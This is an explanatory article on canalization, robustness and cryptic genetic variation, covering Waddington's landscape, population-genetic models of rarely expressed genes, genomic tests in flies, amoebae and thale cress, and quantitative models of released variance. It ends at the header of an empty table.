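# Canalization, Robustness and Hidden Genetic Variation Released in New Environments

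## What canalization, robustness and hidden genetic variation are

Canalization is the evolved resistance of a trait to genetic or environmental disturbance. The British embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington introduced the term in 1942 to explain why wild members of a species develop much the same way even though they carry different genes and grow up under different conditions. Some of their genetic differences have little or no effect under usual conditions and cause heritable differences in traits only under rare ones. Biologists call these genetic differences cryptic, or hidden, genetic variation.

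Hidden variation interests biologists mainly because of what it might do when conditions change. A population that depends on new mutations adapts slowly, because a useful mutation can take a long time to arise, and chance often eliminates it while only a few individuals carry it. Standing variation, meaning genetic differences already present in the population, is available immediately. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, regard the hidden part of it as the key to long-term survival and major evolutionary change. Ledón-Rettig, Pfennig and colleagues (2014), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Natural Populations*, accept that hidden variation can fuel evolution in the laboratory, but they think biologists know little about how often it helps or hinders adaptation in the wild.

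### Genotype, phenotype and variance

An organism's genotype is its inherited genetic makeup. Its phenotype is the characteristics it develops, such as size, colour and behaviour. Many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles, and a gene's place on its chromosome is called its locus. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, so a locus with two alleles, A and B, allows three genotypes: AA, AB and BB. Waddington (1942), in *The epigenotype*, pointed out that a complex of developmental processes lies between genotype and phenotype. An allele that alters an early step need not alter the finished animal.

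Natural selection makes an allele more common if its carriers leave more offspring than others do. Stabilizing selection keeps a trait near an intermediate value by removing extremes. Drift is change in allele frequencies by chance, which happens because each generation inherits only a sample of the previous generation's alleles. Small samples fluctuate more, so drift is stronger in small populations. Its strength depends on the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift as the real one. This is often well below the actual number of individuals, for instance after a population crash. As Ledón-Rettig and colleagues explain, drift outweighs selection when an allele's advantage or disadvantage is smaller than 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size. If N is 500, that means a difference in reproductive success of less than 0.1%.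 If an allele has no effect on the phenotype, drift alone governs its frequency.

Geneticists measure how much a trait varies by its variance, the average squared distance of individuals from the population mean. Additive genetic variance is the part due to the summed effects of alleles. It determines the response to selection because parents pass on single alleles, not whole genotypes. Most traits depend on many loci. Paaby and Gibson estimate that well over 1,000 loci each add roughly a millimetre to human height.

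The effect of an allele may depend on the alleles at other loci, which is called epistasis, or on the environment, which is called gene-by-environment interaction. A reaction norm is the set of trait values that one genotype produces across a range of environments. On a graph of trait value against environment, each genotype has its own line, and lines that are not parallel show gene-by-environment interaction.

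### A worked example

In an imaginary population of moths, wing length depends on a single locus. The moths normally develop at 25°C, with regular cool spells at 18°C, and have never experienced 32°C. The locus has two equally common alleles, A and B, and the moths mate at random, so a quarter are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB.

| Genotype | Share of population | Wing at 18°C | Wing at 25°C | Wing at 32°C |
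|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1/4 | 17 mm | 20 mm | 18 mm |
| AB | 1/2 | 17 mm | 20 mm | 20 mm |
| BB | 1/4 | 17 mm | 20 mm | 22 mm |

At 25°C the genotypes do not differ in wing length, so the genetic variance is zero and selecting for longer wings would have no effect. At 32°C the mean is still 20 mm, but the genetic variance is 2 mm². For one such locus, the additive genetic variance is 2p(1 − p)a², where p is the frequency of B and a is the change in wing length for each copy of B. Here p is 0.5 and a is 2 mm. When many loci vary independently, their contributions to the variance add up.

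If only the 22 mm moths breed at 32°C, all their offspring are BB and reach 22 mm in the same heat. If raised at 25°C, those offspring have 20 mm wings like any other moth. The genetic difference is present at both temperatures but affects wing length only at 32°C. The variance released also depends on the frequency the allele has reached through drift. With B at 10%, the variance at 32°C would be 0.72 mm², and with B at 1%, only about 0.08 mm².

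In the 18°C column, cold shortens every wing by 3 mm but reveals no genetic variance, because all three genotypes respond alike. This is plasticity, the capacity of a genotype to develop differently under different conditions. A change in the average is therefore not evidence that hidden variation has been released.

A second locus, like temperature, could determine whether the variation is visible. Suppose A and B differ in effect only in moths that carry a rare allele elsewhere in the genome. Epistasis would then hide the variation except in the few individuals that inherit the right combination, whereas a heatwave acts on the whole population at once. Paaby and Gibson mention interbreeding between separate populations as one source of new combinations.

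They use the term conditional neutrality for an allele that affects the phenotype in one environment but not in another. Conditional neutrality seems common. In one nematode study they cite, 59% of 308 genetic differences that altered the activity of distant genes did so only at a particular temperature, compared with 8% of 188 that altered the activity of nearby genes. For a variant with a conditional effect to be cryptic, the condition that reveals it must also have been rare in the population's history. If the moths experienced 32°C every summer, selection would regularly act on A and B, and the difference between them would be ordinary variation with a seasonal effect.

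### Canalization and Waddington's landscape

Waddington claimed in 1942 that natural selection has adjusted development so that it reaches one definite end-result despite minor variations in conditions. *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* (Waddington, 1953), which reported his best-known fly experiments, opens with a version of this claim that covers "slight abnormalities of the genotype or of the external environment".

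The idea grew out of embryology. In a textbook, Waddington (1956) observed that animal tissues are rather distinct from one another and stay distinct when an experimenter interferes. When an amphibian embryo is treated with lithium, for example, a tissue usually switches from one recognizable type to another. Intermediates are rare, and those that occur often develop into something more normal later. Waddington added that thresholds protect each path of development, so a mildly disturbed tissue still tends to reach its normal end state.

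Waddington pictured canalization as an epigenetic landscape, in which a ball rolls down a slope cut by branching valleys, entering one valley at each fork. The ball represents a developing tissue, its path represents the course of development, and the foot of each valley represents a finished organ or tissue. If a small push sends the ball up the side of a valley, it rolls back to the floor. A hard enough push sends it over the ridge into the next valley, where it reaches a different but still recognizable endpoint. Steeper sides mean stronger canalization. In a later drawing, Waddington showed the underside of the slope, where ropes tied to pegs representing genes pull the surface into shape. Two individuals can have rather different ropes under much the same valley, and the differences may matter only once a main rope breaks.

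The chapter *Rules and Reciprocity* applies the landscape to growth. An underfed rat gains weight rapidly once it returns to a normal diet, and it rejoins the growth curve of a rat that was never underfed. In the landscape, the ball has ridden up around an obstacle and come back down to the valley floor. The two rats may still differ in ways that can't be seen from their weight.

The landscape has lasted well as a picture of development, but it shows a single surface, while a claim about canalization has to specify a trait and a disturbance. For example, the number of an insect's legs may hardly respond to temperature while its body size responds strongly. The landscape also doesn't show how the valleys became steep, which is where canalization and robustness differ.

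### Canalization, robustness and hidden variation compared

Robustness is low sensitivity of a trait to a stated kind of disturbance, whether or not that insensitivity evolved for the purpose. An experimenter can establish it by disturbing the system and measuring what changes. Canalization is robustness that exists because evolution made the trait more resistant to disturbance than it used to be. A trait can therefore be robust without being canalized. For example, halving the amount of an enzyme often has little effect on the output of a metabolic pathway because other steps also limit the flow, and no past selection for stability is needed to explain this. Paaby and Gibson cite the view that much developmental robustness is likewise built into the logic of gene regulation, though they allow that continuing stabilizing selection may help maintain it.

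Hidden genetic variation, unlike canalization and robustness, is a class of genetic differences, and a population can have a lot or a little of it regardless of how robust its members are. A highly inbred strain may be strongly canalized and have almost no hidden variation, since its members carry the same alleles. Conversely, alleles like A and B in the moth may have had no effect at 25°C since they arose, without any evolved mechanism to suppress their effects. The release of hidden variation in an experiment is therefore weak evidence for canalization. It shows that the undisturbed trait was robust to those alleles, which had survived in the population, but not how the trait would respond to a random new mutation.

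Biologists also divide canalization by the type of disturbance. Genetic canalization is evolved resistance to the effects of alleles, and environmental canalization is evolved resistance to conditions such as temperature or diet. The moth illustrates the difference, setting aside how its responses evolved. Between 18°C and 25°C, its wings are sensitive to temperature but not to the A and B alleles. If the three genotypes instead had wings of 18, 20 and 22 mm at every temperature, the wings would be sensitive to the alleles but not to temperature. The two types of resistance may share mechanisms, though how far they do has to be determined case by case. For instance, heat and mutation can both cause proteins to misfold, so a protein such as Hsp90, which helps others to fold, could in principle protect against either.

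Robustness is also compatible with plasticity. Paaby and Gibson point to the castes of social insects, where a species develops in two or more distinct forms, each of which may itself be robust. In the landscape, these forms would be separate valleys, and the environment would determine which one development follows.

### Novel and stressful environments

An environment is stressful if it lowers survival or reproduction, and novel if the population has rarely or never encountered it. Only novelty bears directly on whether selection has had the chance to act on an allele's effects. Researchers often speak of "novel or stressful" environments as though the words were interchangeable, and the 2026 paper *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation* still pairs them this way.

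Stressful conditions can be normal for a population. American toad embryos hatch in response to water mould, which infects the eggs. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues describe a study that found less genetic variance in hatching rate when the mould was present than when it was absent. Infection was frequent at the field site, and the researchers concluded that the mould was the usual condition there and had long exerted selection on hatching. Treating infection as the unusual environment because it is harmful would therefore reverse the comparison. A new environment can also be harmless, such as an island with new food and no predators.

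In *Does the definition of a novel environment affect the ability to detect cryptic genetic variation?*, Riley, Oostra and Plaistow (2023) distinguish novelty from stress and divide novel environments into two kinds. An absolute novel environment contains something absent from the population's past, such as a pollutant, a predator or a new type of food. An extreme one changes the frequency or magnitude of a familiar condition, such as summer heat. Theory suggests that extreme environments should reveal less hidden variation than absolute ones, because selection has already shaped the response to milder versions of them. However, the distinction did not explain a significant part of the differences among the studies they pooled.

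Novelty and stress overlap. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* describes one way this happens, in which a novel environment disrupts an organism's internal regulation, development starts to break down, and alleles whose effects are normally suppressed begin to matter. Fitness could then fall because of the stress, the released alleles or both. Separating these causes requires comparing different genotypes in the same environment.

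### What released variation could do to fitness

Greater variance helps a population only if some of the new trait values are better than the old ones. There are three broad possibilities.

The variation that a new environment releases may be mostly harmful. Selection cannot remove a harmful allele while it has no effect, so such alleles can build up. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues give the example of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in which 99.9% of individuals are hermaphrodites. Selection therefore seldom acts on genes that are active only in males, and the males mate poorly compared with those of related species that have separate sexes.

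Another possibility is that past exposure has screened out the worst alleles. If the moths experience 32°C once in several hundred generations, each hot spell removes some of the alleles that do serious harm in heat and leaves the tolerable ones, which then drift until the next hot spell. Exposure has to be occasional, because frequent exposure would use up the variation and very rare exposure would hardly screen it. Ledón-Rettig and colleagues treat the frequency of past exposure and the strength of selection during it as a main influence on the hidden variation that is released. They expect rarer exposure to leave a wider range of effects.

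The effects may also be random in direction. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* predicts random directions, including maladaptive ones, for alleles that selection has never acted on. The moth shows this pattern at 32°C, where some wings are longer, some are shorter and the mean is unchanged.

However, variation that affects a trait at random does not affect fitness at random. Suppose a moth's loss of fitness is proportional to the squared difference between its wing length and the best length. The average loss is then the squared distance of the mean from the best length, plus the variance. If 20 mm is still best at 32°C, the release raises the average loss from 0 to 2 and benefits no moth. If 22 mm is now best, the average loss also rises at first, from 4 to 6, but a quarter of the moths already have ideal wings, and selection can spread their alleles.

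The three possibilities predict different distributions of fitness across many genotypes in a new environment. Mostly harmful variation should produce a long tail of poor performers and few genotypes that do better than before. Screening should shorten that tail. Random effects should spread fitness about evenly in both directions if the population starts some way from the new optimum. An increase in the variance of a trait such as wing length is compatible with all three possibilities.

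## Population genetics: how variation builds up for conditions that are rarely met

Selection cannot remove harmful alleles while they have no effect. Population geneticists have calculated how much selection weakens when a gene matters only in rare conditions, how common harmful alleles then become, and at what point drift has more influence than selection. These calculations do not require any mechanism that suppresses the effects of alleles.

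### Selection on a gene that few individuals express

An organism expresses a gene when its cells use the gene to make a product, usually a protein. Some genes are active only in one sex, during an infection or when an animal is starving. Van Dyken and Wade (2010) modelled a gene that every individual carries and passes on but only a fraction φ (phi) of individuals express.

To keep the algebra short, suppose that each individual has a single copy of the gene. A harmful allele reduces the fitness of individuals that express it from 1 to 1 − s and has no effect in the rest. The average fitness of its carriers is then

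φ(1 − s) + (1 − φ) = 1 − φs.

Selection against the allele is therefore as weak as if it cost every carrier φs.

Expression can also be rare in time, as when the whole population expresses the gene but only in one generation out of g. Fitness multiplies across generations, so the average relative fitness per generation is the g-th root of 1 − s, which is close to 1 − s/g when s is small. This matches the earlier result with φ = 1/g. Van Dyken and Wade found that rarity in space and rarity in time have approximately equal effects, even when the population lives in patches with little migration between them. The equivalence fails for very harmful alleles. A lethal allele loses a tenth of its copies each generation if a tenth of the population expresses it each time, but it loses all of them the first time the whole population expresses it.

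New mutations replace the harmful alleles that selection removes. If mutation produces them at a rate u per generation and their frequency is q, selection removes about φsq per generation. The two balance when

q = u/(φs).

A gene that a tenth of the population expresses should carry harmful alleles at ten times the usual frequency. As long as these alleles are still rare, the genetic variance that appears when everyone expresses the gene is also about ten times as large.

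This balance holds only while selection is stronger than drift. For a gene that few individuals express, φs rather than s must exceed the limit of 1/(2N) given earlier, so drift is stronger when φ falls below about 1/(2Ns).

The table applies these formulas to an allele with s = 0.001 in a population with an effective size of 100,000 and a mutation rate of one in a million. The last column gives the chance that a new allele eventually replaces all others (fixation), calculated with a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura.

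| Share expressing the gene (φ) | Selection felt (φs) | 2Nφs | Frequency at balance | Chance of fixation, relative to a neutral allele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.001 | 200 | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 1 in 10 | 0.0001 | 20 | 1% | 4 in 100 million |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00001 | 2 | 10% | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.2 | no balance | 90% |

The change is abrupt. At one individual in ten, selection still almost always prevents fixation, but at one in a thousand the allele behaves nearly like a neutral one. The boundary in this example is about one in 200. Even a neutral mutation rarely spreads, but mutations keep arising, and given enough time some of the harmful ones will reach high frequency.

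Van Dyken and Wade found that rare expression increases sequence variation most in large populations. In a population with an effective size of only 500, an allele with a selection coefficient (s) of 0.001 has a 2Ns of just 1 even when every individual expresses the gene. Selection on that allele is already weak compared with drift, so weakening it further through rare expression makes little difference.

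### Plasticity load

Harmful alleles may be rare at any one gene, but the fitness losses they cause add up over many genes. At a gene that everyone expresses, their frequency is u/s and each carrier loses s, so the average loss is u. At a gene that only a fraction φ of individuals express, the frequency is u/(φs), so the average loss among individuals in the rare environment is u/φ. Neither average depends on s, as long as selection still outweighs drift.

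If u is one in a million and φ is 1/100, the loss per gene is one in 10,000. With 1,000 such genes contributing to survival in the rare environment, fitness there falls by almost 10%, compared with 0.1% if everyone always expressed them. Van Dyken and Wade call this mutational loss from plasticity the plasticity load. They conclude that it is greater for genes that are expressed more rarely, and that it makes organisms less well adapted to rare environments.

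If a gene is expressed even more rarely, drift can fix a broken allele, and the gene may decay into a pseudogene, a remnant that no longer makes a working product. The locus then has no variation left to release, because every individual has the same defect. Very rare expression can therefore reduce hidden variation as well as increase it.

Weak selection also slows the spread of helpful alleles. In a large population, a new allele with a small advantage s has a chance of about 2s of becoming established. If the allele gives a 1% advantage when expressed, but only one carrier in 100 expresses it, that chance falls from about 2% to 0.02%.

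Two earlier models had applied this reasoning to species that live in several habitats. Biologists had usually explained specialization by trade-offs, in which an allele that improves performance in one habitat reduces it in another. In 1994 Tadeusz Kawecki showed that generalists are at a disadvantage even without trade-offs, because mutations that are harmful in one habitat and neutral in the others build up, especially those that are harmful in the habitats that the fewest individuals use. In Michael Whitlock's 1996 model, a specialist species also fixes helpful mutations faster than a generalist does, so it can better keep pace with evolving parasites, prey and competitors. The decline in performance in a rarely used habitat can also reinforce itself, because individuals that avoid the habitat then leave more offspring, which further weakens selection on the genes needed there.

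### Masel's argument that occasional exposure helps

By the reasoning so far, hidden variation should consist mostly of harmful alleles, unless occasional exposure lets selection remove the worst ones. Joanna Masel modelled this process in 2006 and argued that it can leave hidden variation richer in useful alleles than new mutations are. In her model, some alleles are harmful in every environment, for example because they produce proteins that cannot fold. Others are harmful now but could be useful in a future environment. Masel assumed that alleles harmful in every environment do more damage, so a low level of exposure removes mainly those.

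Using the values in the table, suppose that alleles that are harmful everywhere have s = 0.1, potentially useful ones have s = 0.001, and one individual in 1,000 expresses them. Then 2Nφs is 20 for the harmful alleles, so selection keeps them rare. It is 0.2 for the potentially useful alleles, so they drift and some become common. Masel found substantial enrichment for potentially useful alleles over a wide range of realistic values, including values that apply to the altered proteins that yeast cells make when they carry the prion [PSI+], a self-propagating form of a protein.

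By the same arithmetic, purging fails when φ drops below about one in 20,000, because drift then outweighs selection against the bad alleles. Below that point, both kinds of allele accumulate at the rate mutation produces them, and the enrichment disappears. If φ is above about one in 200, selection keeps the potentially useful alleles rare too. In a population of this size, exposure therefore improves the mix most when between one individual in 20,000 and one in 200 expresses the variation. A larger population moves both limits towards rarer exposure but does not change the ratio between them, which depends only on how much worse the bad alleles are.

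The weak point of the argument is its assumption that alleles harmful under present conditions will tend to be harmful in future ones. If present harm does not predict future usefulness, purging leaves fewer alleles but does not raise the proportion that will be useful. The assumption is most plausible for gross defects such as misfolded proteins, which are likely to be harmful in any environment. It is less plausible for an allele that slightly changes wing length, since a length that is slightly wrong today could be right or even more wrong after the next environmental change.

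When a population rarely meets a condition, the length of time between exposures also matters. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* models a population of constant size in which occasional environmental changes kill every individual that lacks plasticity. Between changes, mutation destroys plasticity at a rate m, and individuals without it may have an advantage s. The expected time for the population to lose its plasticity is always at least as long as in an environment that never changes.

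Suppose that m is one in 100,000 and maintaining plasticity does not reduce fitness. After about 69,000 generations without a crisis, half the population has lost it. If plasticity lowers fitness by 0.1%, the same loss takes only about 4,600 generations, and after 16,000 generations a population of 100,000 would be expected to have about one plastic individual left. A crisis every 1,000 generations would kill only 1% to 2% of the population in either case, because few defective copies would have had time to build up. Rare crises can therefore preserve an ability while killing few individuals, but after a single long gap the next crisis can wipe out the population.

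### Genes that also matter in common conditions

The models above treat a gene as either on or off. But many genes that are active in a rare condition also affect traits in common ones, an overlap biologists call pleiotropy. An allele that damages such a gene also lowers fitness in common conditions, where selection can remove it.

Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, built a model of this protection. Each trait has an underlying value, and a number r between 0 and 1 describes where it matters. At r = 1 it affects only the rarely expressed phenotype, and at r = 0.5 it contributes equally to the rare and the common one. Fitness falls as either phenotype moves away from its optimum. If V is the variance of the underlying value, then from one generation to the next

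new V = V/(1 + 2SV) + M.

Here M is the variance that mutation adds each generation, and S is the strength of stabilizing selection, averaged over the rare and common conditions. The fraction describes how selection shrinks the variance. If S is zero, V grows by M every generation.

While no individual expresses the rare phenotype, S is (1 − r)² times a constant. Wang and DuBose set this constant to 1 and M to 0.01 in their simulations. With these values, a trait that matters only in the rare condition reaches a variance of 0.5 after 50 generations without expression, and its expected fitness in that condition falls from 1 to 0.71. For a trait with r = 0.5, the variance levels off near 0.15 and expected fitness stays at about 0.97.

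Selection in the common condition explains only part of this difference. In the model, a trait with r = 0.5 also contributes half as much to the rare phenotype, so a given variance reduces fitness less in the rare condition. If the variance had still risen to 0.5, this smaller contribution alone would have kept fitness at 0.89. The lower variance alone would have kept it at 0.88. The two effects are about equally important, and the smaller contribution follows from how the model defines pleiotropy.

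Wang and DuBose also simulated 1,000 asexual individuals with 20 traits for 50 generations in which none expressed the rare phenotype. The phenotype's fitness fell rapidly when each trait affected only one condition. Even a low degree of pleiotropy slowed the decline considerably, and a high degree slowed it further. Further calculations, which simulations confirmed, showed that pleiotropy mattered most when expression was rare and quickly became less important as expression became more frequent. The pattern was similar whether a few individuals expressed the phenotype in every generation or the whole population expressed it at intervals.

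The protection can erode. The rare phenotype decayed faster when r could mutate, because selection in the common condition could then change how much each trait contributed to either phenotype. The value of r tended to settle when the optimum for the common condition was close to the present trait value, but rose or fell when the optimum was further away. Wang and DuBose note that drift would weaken the protection in small populations, where selection is inefficient in common conditions as well.

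Pleiotropy protects a rarely used ability because selection in common conditions removes alleles that would otherwise build up as hidden variation. A population that uses the same genes in common and rare conditions should therefore cope better with a rare condition, but it should also release less new variation when that condition arrives. The largest stores of hidden variation should be in genes that have little effect in common conditions.

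Pleiotropy can also make a hidden allele common. *Role of Pleiotropy in the Evolution of a Cryptic Developmental Variation* traced a hidden difference in how the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* develops its vulva partly to a change in the gene *nath-10*. The same change affects sperm number and egg-laying rate, and it gives worms a strong competitive advantage in the laboratory. It may have spread in the standard laboratory strain because of this advantage, so a high frequency alone is not enough to show that a hidden allele has drifted.

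### Genomic tests

Geneticists can use DNA sequences to test whether selection is weaker on rarely expressed genes. Nonsynonymous changes in a gene alter the protein it encodes, unlike synonymous changes. If selection is weaker, nonsynonymous differences should be more common both within a species (diversity) and between lineages (divergence). Other processes can produce one of these patterns, so the tests consider several together.

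The gene *bicoid* allows a numerical test. Fruit fly mothers put its product into their eggs, where it determines which end becomes the head. Males carry the gene but do not express it, so φ is 1/2 and harmful alleles should be twice as common as at a similar gene that both sexes express. Barker, Demuth and Wade (2005), in *Maternal Expression Relaxes Constraint on Innovation of the Anterior Determinant, bicoid*, compared *bicoid* with *zen*, which arose from the same ancestral gene by duplication and which embryos of both sexes express. They sequenced one fly from each of ten strains of *Drosophila melanogaster* and nine of *D. simulans*.

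Nonsynonymous diversity was 2.18 times as high in *bicoid* as in *zen* in *D. melanogaster*, and 2.68 times as high in *D. simulans*. At silent sites, which do not affect the protein, the ratios were 1.08 and 0.89. Since the silent sites hardly differed, neither a higher mutation rate in *bicoid* nor a difference in effective population size can explain the result. Barker and colleagues assumed that the average mutation is equally harmful in both genes, but the ratios would be the same if the *bicoid* protein tolerated change better. The two species are not independent evidence on this point, because they inherited the same pair of genes. The counts are also small. In *D. melanogaster*, two copies of *bicoid* differ on average at only about one nonsynonymous site.

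The soil amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as single cells while food lasts. When the cells starve, they gather into a multicellular body in which some die to form a stalk and others become spores. Many generations of solitary growth separate these episodes. In *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe*, de Oliveira, Castillo Morales and colleagues (2019) identified 1,650 genes with more than 90% of their expression in the social stage and examined them in the genomes of 67 wild strains. These genes had higher diversity and divergence than the background set.

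Conflict could also explain unusual evolution in social genes, because strains that share a body compete to become spores. If conflict maintained several competing alleles at a gene, those alleles should be at intermediate frequencies. Tajima's D, a statistic that rises when intermediate frequencies are common, was slightly but not significantly lower in the social genes than in the background set (−0.71 against −0.65). Removing the 13 social genes that showed signs of such balancing selection left the result unchanged. An arms race in which new alleles repeatedly replaced old ones would have reduced diversity, but diversity was higher in the social genes.

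de Oliveira and colleagues also considered whether the social genes might simply be unimportant. Diversity remained high in social genes with conserved sequences and expression, and also after they removed the genes with the lowest expression. The social genes contained more obvious damage than expected, too. In 79 of them, at least one strain had a mutation that cuts the protein short, when random sets of genes of the same size usually gave between 46 and 72.

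Synonymous diversity was also higher, which a higher mutation rate could produce. However, the nonsynonymous share of the differences increased too, and a higher mutation rate alone would not change that share. A group of non-social genes not expressed at any stage the researchers measured showed the same pattern. This counts against an explanation specific to social life, though some of those genes may have no function.

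Across several classes of genes, the proportion of social-stage genes accounted for 96% of the variation in diversity and 86% of the variation in the rate of protein evolution. Because there are only a handful of classes and some overlap, the checks on conflict and importance are stronger evidence than these percentages.

Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, tested the idea in thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, across a much wider range of conditions, using gene expression data from more than 300 studies and 200 experimental treatments. Genes whose expression was more specific to particular treatments had higher nonsynonymous diversity and divergence but no stronger signs that selection had favoured new alleles, so rapid adaptation is an unlikely cause of the divergence. The pattern remained after they controlled for expression level,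 gene length, DNA composition, tissue specificity and technical differences between studies. Several of these could otherwise have explained the pattern, since genes with low expression, for example, tend to evolve quickly.

Causation could still run the other way. A gene whose product matters little can tolerate both changes to its protein and the loss of its expression in most conditions, and none of these controls measures how much a gene matters. In three fish species, *Inter-individual gene expression variability implies stable regulation of brain-biased genes across organs* found a fairly weak correlation between more variable expression among individuals and weaker selection against protein changes. The variable genes need not be ones that few individuals use, so loose regulation and weak selection can occur together for other reasons. The amoeba study's check on conserved genes addresses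 this objection more directly than the plant data do.

Genes whose expression differs between conditions are also not necessarily expressed rarely. In *Arabidopsis lyrata*, a relative of thale cress, *Cis-regulatory evolution spotlights species differences in the adaptive potential* found that genes that respond to stress had evolved under stronger constraint than genes that do not. Part of the difference may arise because the non-responding genes had unusually few synonymous changes, which raises their ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous change. But the result is compatible with the theory, because a gene that becomes more active under stress may also be active the rest of the time, and a plant may meet the stress often.

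Individuals should vary little in how they respond to a condition that their population meets often. A tropical butterfly with wet-season and dry-season forms fits this prediction. Both seasons return every year, so alleles that impair the response to either one are soon exposed to selection. *Strong phenotypic plasticity limits potential for evolutionary responses to climate change* compared gene expression in families raised under both seasonal conditions. The families differed widely in their average expression but responded to the seasons in very similar ways. In the 158 genes whose seasonal response did differ between families, rare alleles were somewhat more common than in the other 14,749 genes (p = 0.041), which is modest evidence that selection is holding new variants at low frequency.

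## Quantitative models: why a new environment reveals variation even without a buffer

Genetic variance often rises when animals develop under unusual conditions or carry a mutation of large effect. The usual explanation is a buffer, a gene or mechanism that suppresses the effects of other genetic differences until something disables it. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) describes a current version of this idea, in which a change in the environment or the genome interferes with buffer genes and unmasks the variation. But Hermisson and Wagner argue in *Evolution of Phenotypic Robustness* that stabilizing selection can produce the same rise without any buffer, and they published a full mathematical treatment in 2004.

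### A two-locus example

Each locus's contribution to the additive genetic variance is its heterozygosity times the square of its effect. Heterozygosity is the share of individuals that carry two different alleles at the locus. Under random mating it equals 2p(1 − p), which gives the formula used earlier for the moths.

Suppose that wing length now depends on two loci, and that a new environment swaps their effects.

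| Locus | Heterozygosity | Usual effect | Usual variance | New effect | New variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 mm | 0.005 mm² | 1 mm | 0.5 mm² |
| B | 0.01 | 1 mm | 0.01 mm² | 0.1 mm | 0.0001 mm² |
| Total | | | 0.015 mm² | | about 0.5 mm² |

The variance rises about 33-fold, although no buffer has failed. If the two loci mutate equally often, a new mutation has the same average squared effect in both environments, 0.505 mm². The variance rises because the locus with the large effect in the old environment is one where almost every moth has the same alleles, while the locus with the large effect in the new environment is one where half the moths are heterozygous.

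The variance in the population can rise even if the new environment makes wings less sensitive to mutation. Suppose the effect of A increases only to 0.5 mm. The average squared effect of a new mutation then falls to 0.13 mm², about a quarter of its usual value, but the variance in the population still increases eightfold.

### Why common alleles tend to have small effects

The example assumes that the common allele has the small effect and the rare one the large effect. Stabilizing selection tends to produce this arrangement. Suppose that fitness falls by k times the squared distance from the best wing length, and that the population's mean is already at the best length. A rare allele that changes wing length by a, in either direction, then costs its carriers about ka². If mutation produces such alleles at a rate u, the balance between mutation and selection holds them at a frequency of

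q = u/(ka²).

The heterozygosity of a rare allele is about 2q, so the locus contributes 2qa² to the variance. This equals 2u/k, which does not depend on the effect a. In the usual environment, loci with large and small effects contribute equally, because selection has made the large-effect alleles correspondingly rare.

If a new environment changes the effect from a to b, the contribution becomes

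(2u/k) × (b²/a²).

If half the loci have an effect of 1 mm and half an effect of 2 mm, and a new environment swaps the effects of the two groups, the first group's contribution to genetic variance quadruples and the second's falls to a quarter. If the two groups contributed equally before the swap, the total variance is now 2.125 times its former value, though the average effect of a new mutation has not changed. Much larger increases come from alleles with almost no effect in the usual environment, which drift can carry to high frequency.

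Richardson, Uppendahl and colleagues (2013), in *Histone Variant HTZ1 Shows Extensive Epistasis with, but Does Not Increase Robustness*, make the same point with a gene that has two alleles, X1 and X2. To put numbers on their example, suppose 60 of 100 possible mutations have no effect with X1, 60 have no effect with X2, and 40 have no effect with either. The two alleles confer equal robustness. A population with X1 accumulates mutations that X1 makes harmless, and replacing X1 with X2 exposes up to 20 of them. Replacing X2 with X1 in a population that evolved with X2 would likewise expose up to 20.

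### The assumptions behind the argument

The new environment has to change the effects of different loci unevenly. An older model by the geneticist J. M. Rendel does not allow this, because all genetic effects in it grow or shrink together. In his model, the effects of many genes add up to one underlying quantity, and a curve converts this quantity into the visible trait. Where the curve is flat, genetic differences hardly affect the trait. A major mutation or a heat shock moves the population to a steeper part of the curve, and the variance rises. In this model, a rise in variance does imply that new mutations would have larger effects too.

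Hermisson and Wagner point out that the conclusion depends on having only one underlying quantity. With two, the trait can become more sensitive to one and less sensitive to the other. They reread the reports of experiments where researchers had suspected canalization, such as those on fly bristles and mouse whiskers, and found that epistasis varied among loci in all of them. They estimate that the mismatch between old allele frequencies and new effects could account for all the observed increases in variation, if the interactions vary strongly enough. The released variation therefore doesn't show that those animals had a buffer, though they may have had one.

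Stabilizing selection also needs time to make the large-effect alleles rare. If drift had set all the frequencies, an allele's frequency would be unrelated to its effect, and reshuffling the effects would not raise the variance on average. Greg Gibson and Sandra van Helden came close to testing this situation in flies when they crossed a mutation of the gene *Ultrabithorax* into lines from several populations and measured the halteres, the small balancing organs behind the wings. According to Hermisson and Wagner, the unmutated lines differed through drift or because their populations had different optimal values, so selection towards a shared optimum had not reduced the variation among them. The mutation did not increase that variation. In similar experiments on bristle number and on light-sensitive cells in the eye, variation had increased dramatically, but those lines had all experienced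 selection towards the same optimum. The contrast fits the argument, though it is based on only a few traits.

Past exposure to the "new" environment limits how much variation it can reveal. If a fraction φ of individuals has regularly developed there, each locus can contribute at most 1/φ times its usual variance, as with rarely expressed genes.

The scale of measurement also matters. If heat doubled the length of every wing, the variance would quadruple even though the relative effects of the loci stayed the same. The argument also describes the variance soon after the change, because selection in the new environment will start to make the alleles with newly large effects rarer.

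### When selection would favour a buffer

A mechanism that suppresses the effects of mutations benefits only individuals that carry harmful ones, and selection keeps those individuals rare. Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*, derived an upper limit on the advantage of such a mechanism. They start from the load, L, which is the proportion by which the population's average fitness falls short of that of its best type. A perfect buffer would recover all of this loss. But the gene that provides the buffering can itself mutate, at some rate μ, and lose its function. Its advantage is therefore at most about

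L − μ.

For a single gene in a haploid organism, which has one copy of each gene, the load equals the mutation rate, as in the earlier calculation of plasticity load. A duplicate of the gene could serve as a backup, but if it mutates at the same rate as the original, the disadvantage cancels the benefit and selection does not favour it.

The table gives the limit for several kinds of disturbance, assuming a mutation rate of one in 100,000 per gene.

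| Source of the loss | Possible buffer | Greatest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
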